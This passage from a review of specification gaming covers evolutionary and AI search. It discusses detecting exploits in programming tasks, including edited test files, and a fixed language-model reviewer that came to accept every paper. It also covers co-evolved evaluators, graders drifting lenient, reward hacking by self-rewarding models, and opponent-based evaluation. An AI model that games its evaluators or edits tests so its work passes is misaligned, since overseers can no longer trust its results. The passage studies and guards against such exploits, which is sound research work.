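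*EvilGenie* (2025) compares ways of detecting exploits in programming problems: tests the model has not seen, judgement by a language model, checks for edited test files, and human review. It finds that the best choice depends on the purpose. Counting every exploit requires a method that rarely misses one, while someone trying to limit the errors that exploits cause may accept some misses.

### Evaluators that evolve too

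An evaluator that never changes can stop being useful once the candidates have learned to satisfy it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, ran a search for agents that write scientific papers, with a fixed language-model reviewer as the judge. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. Their alternative lets the reviewers evolve alongside the writers:

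1. For a period called an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the candidates.
2. Meanwhile, the system tests new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the new evaluator that does best replaces the old one, provided it beats it.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the next epoch begins.

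In some experiments, new reviewers also had to reject papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. Their score was

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the fractions of good and bad anchor papers judged correctly, and $r$ is the fraction of those earlier papers rejected. A reviewer that rejects everything gets 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither shortcut does well.

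#### What evolving the evaluator gained

A reviewer from a search with fixed evaluators accepted 45 per cent of human papers, but 64 to 86 per cent of papers by the evolved writers. The reviewer selected with the formula above accepted 32 per cent of human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of papers by the writers that had evolved alongside reviewers. It was less accurate on the human papers, at 80 per cent against the first reviewer's 88. Iacob and colleagues call it equally strict with both kinds of paper, but equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and no human experts judged the generated ones.

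A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the papers by a co-evolved writer, compared with 21.8 per cent for a writer that had evolved with a fixed reviewer and a similar amount of search. In programming, where tests can check the result, there were only 28 held-out tasks. The co-evolved agent solved 23 of them (82.1 per cent), compared with 21 (75.0 per cent) without co-evolution.

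#### New ways to fail

Candidates and evaluators that evolve together can adapt to each other. Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write mathematical proofs, and three automated graders marked each agent's proofs of 20 problems. For three of the four agents compared, all three graders gave full marks to the same number of proofs. For the fourth, the best co-evolved agent, the two outside graders gave full marks to eight and nine proofs, while the grader that evolved with it gave full marks to 12. That grader may have been right, since it agreed best with human marks on other proofs. But without its marks, the agent averaged 4.03 out of 7, slightly below the 4.08 of a human-designed agent.

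The anchor is meant to keep the evaluators from becoming too lenient. Iacob and colleagues warn that a weak or biased anchor lets the evaluators drift, while a good one confines them to the judgements it already contains. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes another system in which a measure for judging reports began to pass almost everything after researchers removed the anchors, even as a separate skill score improved. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models that generate their own rewards often fail to become reliable evaluators without outside human data.

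#### Opponents as evaluators

In competitive games, opponents can serve as the evaluators. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs for a three-a-side game of capture the flag at sea. Whenever their system, FAMOU, found a new best program, it added that program to the set of opponents for later programs. FAMOU kept its past champions as opponents, whereas the predators and prey met only recent ones.

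Over three runs with the same language model, FAMOU's programs won 61.7 per cent of games against five opponents not used during evolution, while ShinkaEvolve's programs won 34.2 per cent. ShinkaEvolve kept a fixed set of opponents, and its programs had evolved to beat those particular opponents. They won 78.0 per cent of games against the opponents used in training, slightly more than the 74.3 per cent won by FAMOU's programs.

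Adding champions may not be the main reason for FAMOU's success. FAMOU also gave more weight to opponents that its best program struggled against, and tested promising programs in 20 games per opponent instead of three. In a preliminary check, scores from three games barely correlated with scores from longer tests (0.11). Removing the longer tests lowered the overall score from 0.521 to 0.385, while removing only the added champions lowered it to 0.450, a drop that was not statistically significant. Each of these comparisons used a single run. FAMOU also used more computing time than its rivals, because Li and colleagues matched the number of iterations rather than the total computation.

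### Practical advice and the evidence for it

Lehman and colleagues end their collection by recommending that people who use evolution regularly watch simulated solutions to check that they are valid, and examine their experiments as an adversary would, looking for ways to exploit each design decision. They also advise researchers to doubt their own fitness functions, expect several rounds of repair, and supervise evolution carefully wherever safety depends on the result.

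This advice rests on experience, since nobody seems to have compared experimenters who watched their robots with those who relied on the scores. The cases are still a good argument for watching. Krčah, for example, discovered the somersaults that way. Watching is less useful for programs thousands of lines long. It might not have helped Ofria either, because his organisms behaved differently in the test and in the main population. He noticed the problem from the rising replication rates.

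In experiments, matching simulated noise to a real robot and checking transfer on hardware have both improved results. Looking for exploits as an adversary would can also be automated, as with the paper reviewers that had to reject their predecessors' mistakes. Those reviewers became stricter with generated papers. These tests cover particular systems, and none measures how many exploits a careful experimenter would find by thinking about the score in advance.

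Lehman and colleagues believe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do with a score, though they still get comical results in new simulations. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how often evolution surprises them.
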